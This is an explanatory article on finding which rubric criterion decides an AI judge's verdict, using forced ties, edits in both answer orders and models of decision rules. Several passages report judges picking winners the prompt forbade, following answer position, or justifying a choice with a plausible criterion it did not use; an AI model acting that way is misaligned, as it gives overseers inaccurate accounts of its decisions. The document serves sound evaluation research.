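# Finding which criterion decides an AI judge's verdict: forced ties, controlled counterfactuals and flip rates

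## What it means to ask which criterion decided a verdict

An AI judge is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), that scores texts or chooses between them. It does work once done by human graders, or by formulas that count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that these formulas perform poorly on open-ended questions. A judge typically receives a question, one or more candidate answers and a rubric, which is a written list of what to assess. Each item is a criterion. The judge's final output is its verdict, which can be a winner, a tie, a pass or fail, or an overall score.

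Suppose an AI judge's rubric lists correctness, evidence and clarity, and the judge returns only a winner. It compares two answers to the question of whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain. Answer A reads, "Yes. Air pressure falls as you climb, so water boils at a lower temperature." Answer B reads, "No, the boiling point, being a thing that belongs to the water, is one which stays, wherever one may put the pot, at 100 °C, as the table in a laboratory handbook gives it." A is correct and clear but cites no source. B is wrong and hard to follow, but it cites a table, which holds for sea level.

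When an AI judge picks answer A over answer B, correctness may have decided the verdict, with clarity playing no part. If clarity decided it, the same judge may prefer a well-written but false answer in another case. The verdict could also have come from something outside the rubric, such as A's shorter length or its place at the top of the prompt. A cue is any feature of the input that could change the verdict, whether or not it is also a criterion. One way to tell these cases apart is a forced tie, in which an experimenter edits the answers until they are equal on one criterion, leaves the other criteria unchanged, and runs the judge again.

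### What judges return, and who uses it

Li and colleagues describe a judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), that maps n candidates to a result. Judging is pointwise with one candidate and pairwise with two. Either format can combine several criteria into one output. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a pointwise prompt that lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then asks for one whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Its pairwise prompt allows A, B or a tie.

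The judging format affects which cues influence the verdict. According to the literature reviewed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise judging gives each answer a point of comparison and tends to agree better with people, but it is also more prone to reward wordiness and tone. The order of the answers matters too. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, swapped the two answers in each pair of a judging benchmark, which changed 38.6% of one small model's verdicts and 7.7 to 12.9% of those from the strongest models of the same type. A common remedy is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a preference only if both orders agree and otherwise picks at random.

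Some judges also return a verdict on each criterion. The judge in *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) marks A, B or a tie on every criterion before it names an overall winner. Designers can collect these verdicts in separate requests or all at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly uses separate requests to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression on one quality raises the ratings on the others. *Multi-Crit* (2025) reports that judges of text and images are more likely to favour the same answer across criteria when asked for all the verdicts in one pass, though the effect varied between models.

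Per-criterion verdicts are not enough to identify which criterion decided the overall verdict. Suppose the judge reports that A leads on correctness and clarity, that B leads on evidence, and that A wins. We would expect this result from a judge that gives most weight to correctness, and equally from one that gives most weight to clarity.

The difference matters because benchmarks now use judges to grade answers, and developers use them to filter training data and to supply the reward when training new models with reinforcement learning. Judges also review other models' work. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had three model auditors assess 415 experiments proposed by AI research agents, and the auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares judges with other ways of grading agents on customer-service-style tasks. In ten cases from one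 subset, the agents had committed to an action too early. Two LLM judges passed all ten, while the benchmark's own scoring failed them all. The passes alone don't show whether the judges failed to detect the early commitment or detected it and gave it little weight.

The training case is probably the most worrying. Chen and colleagues warn of "a correct preference on the wrong evaluation basis", where a judge picks the right answer because of its length or formatting, then gives a plausible criterion to justify the choice. Ordinary training of judges does little to prevent this. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the usual method rewards a judge when its final verdict matches the label, but gives no direct supervision at the points where it chooses and weighs criteria. If clear answers are usually correct, a judge that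 responds only to clarity will score well in testing, and a model trained against that judge will be rewarded for clarity.

### Three questions that sound alike

"Which criterion decided the verdict?" can mean at least three things.

Asking which criterion decided a verdict can mean asking which one matters most according to the rubric, and reading the rubric answers that. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, human annotators give each rubric item a weight, the judge marks each item pass or fail, and the score is the weight of the passed items divided by the total weight. Because a fixed formula combines the marks, the written weights are the ones actually used. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that such weights determine how answers rank, and therefore which answers enter training data or earn reward.

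Our mountain judge is different because the model combines the criteria itself. As Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *JudgeProfile*, such a rubric names criteria but leaves the judge to decide their relative importance. They gave one small judge a rubric built from the six qualities that best predicted the reference labels. Its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the weights that best described its choices moved slightly further from the target weights, so the higher accuracy did not show that the judge had adopted the intended priorities.

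The question can also mean: which criterion best predicts the judge's verdicts across many cases? The same study is the largest attempt at this, with 21 judges, 50,013 pairs of answers and 87 qualities such as correctness, specificity and empathy. For each judge the researchers fitted

Pr(A wins) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇),

where each d records which answer the judge rated higher on one quality, each w is the weight of that quality, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weights were stable when the researchers split a judge's data in half, and they differed between judges. One of Google's Gemma models put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, and another put more on empathy than on correctness. This is useful for forecasting what a judge will do. Cao and colleagues are careful to add, though, that the weights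 "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation".

Finally, it can mean asking which criterion, had it been different, would have changed this verdict. A forced tie addresses this question. The question concerns a particular pair and a particular change, and neither a rubric nor a set of fitted weights answers it.

A criterion that predicts an AI judge's verdicts well is easy to mistake for one that produces them. In *What makes the whole?*, Bhat and Varma tested whether the first implies the second. Across summaries, dialogues and essays, scores on individual qualities accounted for 75.5 to 93.4% of the variation in judges' overall scores. After degrading one quality at a time, the researchers concluded that being able to reconstruct an overall score from its parts "does not imply causal sensitivity" to those parts. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman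 and Toni (2026) also distinguish prediction from the effect of an edit, and both from the reason a model gives when asked, which is another kind of evidence with its own problems.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

To find out what would change a verdict, one has to change something. This idea has a long history in philosophy, where one family of theories treats causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines an intervention as a deliberate change to one feature from outside, "overriding its natural causes".

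An edit is useful because it can separate qualities that share a cause. Answer B is both muddled and wrong, perhaps because its writer did not understand boiling. An editor can make B clearer without correcting it by rewriting it as "No. The boiling point belongs to the water, so it stays at 100 °C at any height, as the table in a laboratory handbook shows." The physics is just as wrong and B still cites the handbook, but it now reads about as easily as A. If the judge still picks A, then A did not need its advantage in clarity to win. If the judge switches to B, the verdict depended on that advantage.

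A counterfactual is a claim about how a particular case would have gone if something had been different, such as "If B had been clear, this judge would still have chosen A." *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) makes the usual distinction between interventions, which typically concern effects across a population, and counterfactuals, which concern an individual case. Someone who took an aspirin and lost a headache cannot have the same headache again without the aspirin, but an experimenter can give the same AI judge the same prompt with each version of B and record both verdicts.

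A single rerun can mislead because some judges return different verdicts on identical inputs. When Subramanian repeated 50 requests to each of five hosted models, the verdict came back the same 96 to 100% of the time. The phrase "had B been clear" is also vague, because there are many clear ways to write B and each edit tests only one of them.

Edits also differ in how much they change. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote two replies to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a rubric item and one meant to violate it, and another model judged each reply separately. Over 493 such pairs, the verdict moved in the intended direction 37.7% of the time, stayed the same 44.4% of the time, and moved the wrong way in the rest. The judge did poorly, but two freshly written replies will differ in many ways besides the rubric item, so it is hard to tell what the verdicts depended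 on. *HOLogicBench* (2026), which tests logical reasoning rather than judging, uses a tighter intervention. It alters a single fact in a legal or financial case, keeps the rules fixed, and uses formal checks to confirm that 250 edits change the right answer and 250 control edits do not. Even then, the paper claims only to measure how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the facts, not to identify the model's reasoning.

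Whether an edit should change a verdict depends on the criterion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that changes only a text's register. This edit should not change the verdict if the judge is assessing whether a claim is well calibrated, but it should if the judge is assessing tone.

### Why a correlation cannot settle it

Past verdicts on unedited answers can fail to show which criterion decided them, because the same answer may be better on several criteria. Suppose a log contains 100 pairs of answers, and in 95 of them the clearer answer is also the correct one. A judge that responds only to correctness would pick the clearer answer 95 times, and a judge that responds only to clarity would pick it all 100 times. Clarity correlates strongly with winning in both logs, even though it has no effect on the first judge's verdicts.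 The two judges disagree on only five pairs. If the clearer answer had been correct in all 100, the logs would be identical, and no statistical adjustment could tell the judges apart.

Editing the answers can show which criterion decided the verdict. If B is rewritten to say, in the same tangled style and citing the same handbook, that the boiling point falls to about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, both answers are correct. The judge that responds only to clarity still picks A, while the judge that responds only to correctness should call a tie or choose more or less at random. A judge that weighs all three criteria must now decide between A's clarity and B's evidence, and whichever settles the choice is the resolving criterion for that pair. Judea Pearl ranks causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal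 Revolution* (2018) states the general rule that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A log of past verdicts provides only the first level, seeing, so it can't show how editing an answer would change the verdict.

How bad the problem is depends on the judge and the texts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked four judges for scores on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. When scores are that strongly correlated, a regression can shift weight from one criterion to another with almost no loss of fit. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), however, two judges separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did.

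A high correlation may also come from the essays rather than the judge, because good essays tend to be good in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes most of the raw correlation between essay traits to real differences in ability. That correlation ran from 0.48 to 0.79 for its judges, and averaged 0.26 after a statistical correction for those differences. So even a perfectly discerning judge could leave a log in which clarity and correctness are hard to separate.

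### The procedure

To test which criterion decides a judge's verdict, researchers can choose pairs in which the criteria favour different answers. They edit one or both answers so that the two tie on a single criterion, and check that nothing else of substance has changed. They then run the same judge with the same prompt, in both orders, and record whether the verdict is now A, B or a tie. As controls, they run the judge a second time on unedited pairs, and also run it on pairs with edits of similar size that should make no difference. Only changes beyond those in the controls count as evidence about the criterion. The interpretation of a change depends on how the judge combines its criteria, since the same tie can flip one judge's verdict and leave another's unchanged.

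## How different decision rules respond when one criterion is tied

An AI judge might combine its criteria by any of several rules. To compare how these rules respond to a forced tie, let d_k be the judge's score for answer A on criterion k minus its score for answer B. A positive d_k favours A, a negative one favours B, and zero is a tie, so forcing a tie on criterion j sets d_j to zero.

The two answers about boiling water can also be compared on a fourth criterion, specificity, where B leads because it gives a temperature. If each lead counts as one point, the differences (A minus B) are +1 for correctness, +1 for clarity, −1 for evidence and −1 for specificity.

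### Four rules

A weighted sum gives each criterion a weight w_k, sums the products w_k·d_k, and picks A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, call it probably the most common method of formal decision-making. Under this rule, enough strength on some criteria can make up for weakness on others.

A majority rule picks the answer that leads on more criteria, regardless of how important each criterion is or how large each lead is. Psychologists call this tallying, and *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) notes that someone who relies on it has to guess when both answers lead on the same number of criteria. If every difference is +1, 0 or −1, majority is a weighted sum with equal weights.

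A lexicographic rule ranks the criteria, and the first one on which the answers differ decides the verdict. Psychologists call a common version "take-the-best". Hjortskov and Andersen suggest that voters choose candidates roughly this way: party comes first, and gender and race matter mostly when the candidates share a party. Under such a rule, no advantage on lower criteria can make up for a loss on a higher one. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) considers this unreasonable mainly when the difference on the higher criterion is marginal. For example, a judge that ranks correctness first would prefer an answer with one fewer trivial error, however badly written it was.

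Designers sometimes want this rigidity. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a system that chooses among answers to reasoning problems and gives checks on the evidence priority over an AI judge's score. In an audit of 30 problems, the system overrode the consensus answer eight times and never replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one.

Strict Pareto, the most cautious rule, picks A only if A is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer is better on some criterion, the rule gives no verdict, even when the trade-off looks easy. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, give the example of Lucy, who can spend the summer at home or on her brother's magnificent Riviera estate, where the only drawback is a mildly annoying sister-in-law. Most people would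 expect Lucy to go, but a Pareto comparison can't rank the two options.

### When a tie reverses a weighted sum

Suppose A wins under a weighted sum. Its margin is

M = Σ w_k·d_k,

which is greater than zero. Tying criterion j removes that criterion's contribution, so the new margin is M − w_j·d_j. B wins if the new margin is negative, which happens exactly when

w_j·d_j > M.

If w_j·d_j equals M, the answers draw. If B leads on criterion j, then w_j·d_j is negative and the tie makes A's win larger.

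The new margin is also the combined contribution of all the other criteria. A tie on correctness therefore reverses a win by A only if the other criteria together favour B. If they favour A, A still wins, however large the weight on correctness.

If correctness, clarity, evidence and specificity have weights 6, 3, 2 and 2, then M = 6 + 3 − 2 − 2 = 5 for the boiling-water pair. Tying correctness removes its contribution of 6, so B wins by 1. If A had cited a better source than B's handbook, evidence would favour A as well, M would be 9, and A would still lead by 3 after the tie. Only the first case produces a flip, although correctness has the same weight in both.

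A criterion with little weight can also flip a close decision. In a worked example from Triantaphyllou and colleagues, four criteria have weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.25, and one option beats another by 22.0 to 21.5. Tying the criterion with the lowest weight reverses the result, because it removes a 1.5-point advantage from an option that leads by only 0.5 points overall.

A flip rate, the share of matched cases in which the verdict changes after an edit, therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge. Two testers studying the same judge could report very different flip rates for correctness if one used close pairs and the other used lopsided ones. Both rates could be accurate, but neither would measure how much weight the judge gives correctness. Similarly, if the correctness edits use closer pairs than the clarity edits, correctness may look more important than it is.

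Engineers use nearly the same calculation to check how easily a ranking changes. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), which ranks retired coal sites as places to build fusion plants, computes the smallest percentage change in a criterion's weight that would swap two sites. It divides the gap between their total scores by their difference on the criterion, then expresses the result as a percentage of the weight. For the boiling-water pair, the weight of correctness would have to fall by more than 5/6, or about 83%, to reverse the verdict. The weight of clarity would have to fall by more than 5/3, or about 167%, which would require a negative weight. A forced tie has the same effect on the total as cutting the weight by 100%, so it reverses the verdict for correctness but not for clarity.

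The inequality holds only if criteria contribute independently. But *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) found that for human reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the effect of one criterion depended on the scores for the others.

### The same pair under each rule

Correcting B's physics, as before, ties the two answers on correctness. Here is how each rule responds to that tie, and to ties on clarity or evidence:

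| Rule | Original pair | Correctness tied | Clarity tied | Evidence tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (6, 3, 2, 2) | A by 5 | B by 1 | A by 2 | A by 7 |
| Weighted sum (6, 5, 2, 2) | A by 7 | A by 1 | A by 2 | A by 9 |
| Lexicographic | A | A | A | A |
| Majority | undecided | B | B | A |
| Strict Pareto | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

Under the lexicographic rule, clarity is the resolving criterion once correctness is tied. Under the weighted sum with weights 6, 3, 2 and 2, B wins because evidence and specificity together outweigh clarity, by 4 to 3. Neither outweighs clarity on its own, so this pair has no single resolving criterion under this rule.

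If a judge reliably switches from A to B when one criterion is tied, it isn't following majority or strict Pareto. Under majority, A wins only if it leads on at least one more criterion than B, and a tie removes at most one of A's leads, so the worst A can do is draw. Under strict Pareto, A wins only if it is nowhere worse than B, and it will still be nowhere worse after a tie.

This inference requires a judge that can declare a draw. If the prompt requires a winner, a judge that decides by majority of criteria needs some way to break draws. Suppose it always picks the answer listed second. If a forced tie on one criterion reduces A's win to a draw, the result will look like a reversal whenever B is listed second. Running both orders reveals this, because the judge will pick A when A is listed second.

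A lexicographic judge reverses its verdict from A to B only if the tied criterion was the highest-ranked one on which the answers differed and the next one on which they differ favours B. The size of A's overall lead doesn't matter. If flips become rarer as A's lead on the remaining criteria grows, a weighted sum is therefore the better explanation. If flips depend only on which answer leads on the next criterion, the judge is probably closer to lexicographic.

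### Why one pair cannot identify the rule

With weights of 6, 5, 2 and 2, the weighted sum and the lexicographic rule pick the same winner in every column of the table, so running all those ties would not reveal which of the two rules the judge follows. A pair in which A leads only on correctness and B leads on the other three criteria would distinguish them, because the weighted sum favours B by 3 and the lexicographic rule picks A.

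Some weighted sums give the same verdicts as take-the-best, which follows the highest-ranked criterion on which the answers differ, so even forced ties can't distinguish the two rules. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is greater than all the later ones combined, so the highest-ranked difference always decides the verdict as long as every difference is +1, 0 or −1. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) uses powers of two in this way to write take-the-best as a weighted sum. With finer scores, the two rules can disagree. If correctness has weight 8 and clarity has weight 4, and A is one point more correct but B is three points clearer, the weighted sum favours B by 12 to 8, while take-the-best picks A. On any finite scale, however, even more unequal weights would make the rules agree again.

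Researchers who study human choices have run into the same problem. In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Banavar and Bansak (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of immigrants, political candidates or climate policies, and fitted a model that classified each person's strategy. When they simulated choosers who used a weighted sum with very unequal weights, the model usually classified these choosers as using take-the-best. The distinction matters for a forced tie even if the lesser attributes never change the outcome on the original pairs, because two rules that give the same verdicts on those pairs may give different verdicts on the edited ones.

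Ties may also have changed how some people chose in Banavar and Bansak's experiment. When the two options could share the same level of an attribute, the proportion of people classified as using take-the-best fell from 53.7% to 44.6%, and the proportion classified as using a weighted sum rose from 29.8% to 39.9%. Banavar and Bansak think it unlikely that this happened mainly because ties exposed people who had been using weighted sums all along. If people had merely moved between categories, response times should have shifted in at least two groups, but they shifted only in the take-the-best group. If AI judges also decide differently when a criterion is tied, a forced tie might not show how the judge reached its original verdict.

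The usual solution is to test many pairs, chosen so that the candidate rules disagree. *Measurements of Rationality* constructed 26 choices for this purpose, including six on which a weighted sum and a lexicographic rule gave different answers. It assigned a strategy to a participant only if at least 10 of the 12 relevant choices fitted that strategy, a threshold based on how often random choices would fit as well. *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* left a participant unclassified if two strategies fitted equally well. Anyone testing an AI judge could adopt both practices.

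### What judges do when the rubric leaves the winner open

So far we have assumed that the differences d_k are known. But a judge must first work out which answer leads on each criterion, so a strange verdict could come from a misreading rather than a strange rule. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) built the TradeoffBench benchmark to separate these sources of error.

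TradeoffBench has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: it must be correct, include two supporting facts, follow a format, stay under a word limit and contain a required word. A program confirms every pass and fail. In one pair, the task is to say whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers are correct, but A is over the word limit and B leaves out a supporting fact, so A is better on completeness and B is better on concision.

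The benchmark has 1,345 conflicts like this one, in which each answer leads on at least one criterion. It also has 2,566 dominance controls, in which only one answer leads on any criterion, and 289 equality controls, in which the answers match on all five. The researchers showed judges either the raw text or an exact vector, a list of five entries recording whether A, B or neither leads on each criterion. The vector prompts left out the answers and the names of the criteria, so judges had no answer text to misread. The instructions stated the strict Pareto rule, banned weights, priorities and majority voting, and told the judge to return "underdetermined" for every conflict.

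Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, got every control right when given exact vectors. They still picked a winner in between 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the conflicts. Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion when a judge names a winner without declaring the extra assumption needed to reach it. The term describes only the verdict, not the model's reasoning or intentions. With raw text, the same models got only 45 to 75% of the dominance controls right, so it is much harder to tell whether their verdicts on conflicts came from a bad rule or from misreading the text.

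To find out which assumption the models were adding, the researchers swapped A and B in every vector and kept only the cases where a model picked the same underlying answer both times. In all 577 of these order-stable choices, the models picked the answer that led on more criteria, which is the majority rule the prompt had banned. When the answers led on equal numbers of criteria, no model made a stable choice.

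The perfect result across 577 cases covers only about 7% of the combinations of model and conflict. Position strongly affected two of the models. GLM-4-9B picked a winner in 1,091 conflicts in the original order, but only 176 of those choices stayed the same when the answers were swapped. In another 766 conflicts, it picked whichever answer was labelled A in both orders. Mistral-Small-24B made no stable choices, because it named a winner only when the answer with more leads was also labelled A.

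Rules other than majority can also fit the choices. Pan and colleagues tried lexicographic rules that go through the vector from top to bottom or from bottom to top and stop at the first difference. Five models made stable choices, and starting from the bottom reproduced all of them for three models. Neither direction worked for the other two, GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-14B, so the case for majority is stronger there. An equal-weight sum also fits all 577 choices, but that follows automatically from the majority result. The researchers state that the pattern describes the models' outputs and doesn't reveal any internal weights.

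Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in a further test, in which three models judged every possible vector of five entries, in both orders and three formats. The models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts with reasoning on, and 2,075 times with it off. In one of the two failures with reasoning on, the model overlooked an entry in B's favour. In the other, the model wrote that the criteria were split four to one but still picked the majority answer.

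A judge that follows a stated decision rule may still pick winners without justification when the rubric doesn't state one. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, the raw text of 200 conflicts, with the answers in both orders. When the prompt included the strict Pareto rule, the model picked no winners in 400 judgments. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified and let the model explain itself, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400. In all 176, it correctly reported that each answer led on something, but in 119 it gave no assumption that would justify its choice. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

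Most real rubrics are like the unspecified version, so the pattern in those 176 verdicts helps predict how a judge will respond to forced ties. GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 66% of conflicts where one answer led on two criteria and the other on one, but in 5% where each led on one. When one answer led on four criteria and the other on one, it picked a winner 96% of the time. When the counts were unequal and the model picked a winner, it always chose the answer that led on more criteria.

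If a tester starts with a two-to-one conflict and ties one of the two criteria on which the winner leads, the pair becomes one to one, and these rates suggest that the judge would usually decline to choose. A tester who counted only reversals from A to B would miss this change. The prediction comes from comparing different pairs rather than editing the same pair, and the tasks are artificial, so it needs to be tested directly.

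The final experiment used ordinary answers from MultiPref, a dataset in which people compared responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers took 23 pairs on which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, and told the judges to follow the strict Pareto rule. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and three open-weight models did so more often. In every case, the model had followed the rule but had scored the criteria differently from the people and found no conflict. The d_k in the margin inequality are the judge's own score differences, so an edit that makes two answers equally correct to a person may still leave one ahead in the judge's scores.

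## Making the tie and identifying the criterion that resolves it

Because a judge may score two answers differently even when people consider them equal, a tester has to check each forced tie against the judge's own assessment. The tester also needs to know, before looking at the new verdict, which criteria could have produced it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose pairs with known differences on every criterion. Programmed checks, human ratings or separate questions to the judge can supply these. Prefer pairs in which the criteria left over after the tie will favour different answers.
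2. Run the judge on each unedited pair in both orders. Keep the pairs in which the same answer wins twice, and report how many pairs dropped out.
3. Edit one or both answers so that they tie on one criterion. Ask the judge to compare them on that criterion alone, and check that their standing on the others has not moved.
4. Run the judge on the edited pair in both orders, with the same prompt, layout and settings as before.
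5. If the same answer wins in both orders and leads on exactly one remaining criterion, record that as the resolving criterion. Otherwise record "not identified" and the reason.
6. As a control, repeat the test on pairs in which every listed criterion is tied.

### Why every run needs both orders

With a single order, a tester can't separate a preference for an answer from a preference for its position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why with a simple model. Let θ be the judge's preference for A and β its preference for whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of choosing A over B, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are

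2θ + 2β when A comes first, and
2θ − 2β when B comes first.

Adding the two and dividing by 4 gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives β. Suppose a judge picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when B comes first. The log-odds are about 2.2 and 0, so θ and β are both about 0.55. Half of A's apparent advantage in the first order came from its position. Most judges return a verdict without probabilities, so a tester has to estimate these quantities from repeated runs or many pairs.

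Position bias can be large when the answers are close, as they often are in a forced tie. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles, with no option to call a tie. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judges picked the same position in both orders for 24 to 53% of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. A tester who changes the layout between the baseline and the rerun could therefore mistake the effect of the layout for that of the tie.

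Lowering a judge's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, doesn't remove position bias and can make the judge follow position more consistently. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) uses "position tie" for an item on which all four calls to the judge pick the same position. The rate of position ties was 11.8% at temperature 1 and 27.2% at temperature 0.

If the judge may declare a tie, running both orders has four possible outcomes: the same answer wins twice, the same position wins twice, the judge declares a tie in one order only, or it declares a tie in both. Only the first outcome can identify a criterion that resolves the tie. Breaking disagreements at random, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* does, would credit criteria with wins decided by chance.

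### Four ways to make two answers equal

A tester can raise the weaker answer, lower the stronger one, move both to a middle level, or delete the information on which the criterion depends. For the boiling-water pair, where A is correct and B is wrong, the four ways of tying correctness look like this:

| Method | Edit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the weaker | B says, as tangled as ever, that the boiling point falls with height | The correction may add other merits, such as detail |
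| Lower the stronger | A says, "No. Air pressure falls as you climb, but water boils at the same temperature." | The judge has to choose between two false answers |
| Use a middle level | Both say that the boiling point falls, but wrongly give cold air as the reason | Two edits create more chances of a side effect |
| Delete the information | Neither says whether the boiling point changes | Neither answers the question |

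Improving the weaker answer is usually the best way to make a tie, because the edited pair still resembles the pairs the judge would compare in practice. Making the stronger answer worse is often easier, since there are many ways to make a correct answer wrong, but some judges may give every false answer the lowest score regardless of its other qualities.

Equalizing a criterion is a safer way to take it out of play than deleting it, because a judge may infer the missing values from the information that remains. Bhattacharjya and Kephart's *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps* gives the example of a manager choosing whom to hire. One candidate, Alice, has six years of experience and scores 3 out of 5 for technical skills. Another, Chris, has two years and scores 4. If a tester raises Alice's score to 4, the candidates are tied on technical skills.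 If the tester deletes both scores instead, a judge might assume that Alice has better technical skills because she has more experience, and the tester would have no record of that assumption.

Deleting the information from only one side may also make the same information count for less on the other side. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people to compare pairs of students by their likely college grades. Both students had a score on one shared dimension, such as English skills, and each also had a score on a dimension that the other lacked. People gave more weight to the shared dimension, and warning them against this did not reduce the effect. Removing one student's English score would mean that English was no longer shared, so the other student's English score might get less weight. AI judges may not behave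 the same way, but a tester can avoid the risk by keeping the information on both sides and making it equal.

For a few criteria, deleting the relevant content from one answer makes the two answers equal. If the evidence criterion measures only whether an answer cites a source, cutting the handbook citation from B leaves both answers at zero, a real tie on that criterion.

### Does the common level matter?

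If the judge adds up its criteria, the level at which the answers tie shouldn't affect the verdict. Write the value of answer A as

V(A) = Σ w_k·v_k(a_k),

where a_k is A's level on criterion k, v_k converts that level into a score, and w_k is the weight. Now set both answers to the same level c on criterion j. Each total contains the same term, w_j·v_j(c), so it cancels when we subtract one total from the other:

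V(A) − V(B) = Σ_{k≠j} w_k·[v_k(a_k) − v_k(b_k)].

The common level c has disappeared. Two correct answers and two incorrect answers should produce the same winner, provided that nothing else differs.

Cancelling a tied criterion assumes preferential independence, meaning that how the judge ranks the answers on the remaining criteria doesn't depend on the level at which they tie. Bhattacharjya and Kephart call a criterion on which two options match an "equal attribute" rather than using the older term "irrelevant attribute", because without independence the decision-maker still has to consider the common level.

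A judge would break this assumption if it gave credit for clarity only when an answer is correct, on the view that a clear falsehood is no better than a muddled one. Suppose its total score is correctness × clarity + evidence, where correctness is 1 or 0. Answer A scores 3 for clarity and 0 for evidence, and answer B scores 1 for each. If both answers are correct, A wins by 3 to 2 and clarity is the resolving criterion. If both are wrong, B wins by 1 to 0 and evidence is the resolving criterion.

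Both results are valid, because this judge uses one criterion to choose between two correct responses and another to choose between two incorrect ones. Testers can check for this by tying some pairs at both levels of correctness. If the winner changes with the level more than expected from the controls, they should report the two sets of results separately, because an average would not reflect how the judge decides at either level.

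### When the resolving criterion is identified

A stable winner shows which criterion resolved the tie only if that winner leads on exactly one remaining criterion. The boiling-water pair meets this condition once B's physics is right, because A then leads only on clarity and B only on evidence.

This inference assumes that the judge won't choose an answer that is no better than its rival on any criterion. Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, call the corresponding condition weak dominance, under which a good decision meets some goal that the alternatives do not. Weighted sums and lexicographic rules both satisfy this modest requirement for pairs that differ on at least one criterion that counts. The inference also assumes that no unlisted cue decided the verdict, which the control in step 6 is meant to check.

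The test fails for the following pair. Answer A is correct but hard to follow and cites nothing, while answer B is clear and cites the handbook but gets the physics wrong. The judge picks A. When the tester corrects B's physics, the judge switches to B in both orders.

The switch shows that A needed its lead on correctness to win. It doesn't show which criterion decided the verdict for B, because B now leads on both clarity and evidence, and almost any sensible judge would choose B whichever of the two it used.

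A second tie can repair the test. The tester rewrites A to be as clear as B, which leaves evidence as the only difference. If B still wins in both orders, its lead on evidence is enough to settle the choice once correctness and clarity are equal. To find out whether clarity would also have been enough, the tester goes back to the pair with only correctness tied, and this time ties evidence. Together, the two results help explain the earlier switch:

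| Only evidence differs | Only clarity differs | What settled the choice after the first tie |
|---|---|---|
| B wins | Tie | Evidence |
| Tie | B wins | Clarity |
| B wins | B wins | Not identified: either lead is enough alone |
| Tie | Tie | Not identified: B may have needed both leads |

A judge that produces the result in the third row may still rank one criterion strictly above the other. A lexicographic judge that puts clarity above evidence would choose B in both tests, even though clarity always decides when the answers differ on both criteria. To find out which criterion takes precedence, the tester has to make them conflict, for example by making A clearer than B while B keeps its citation.

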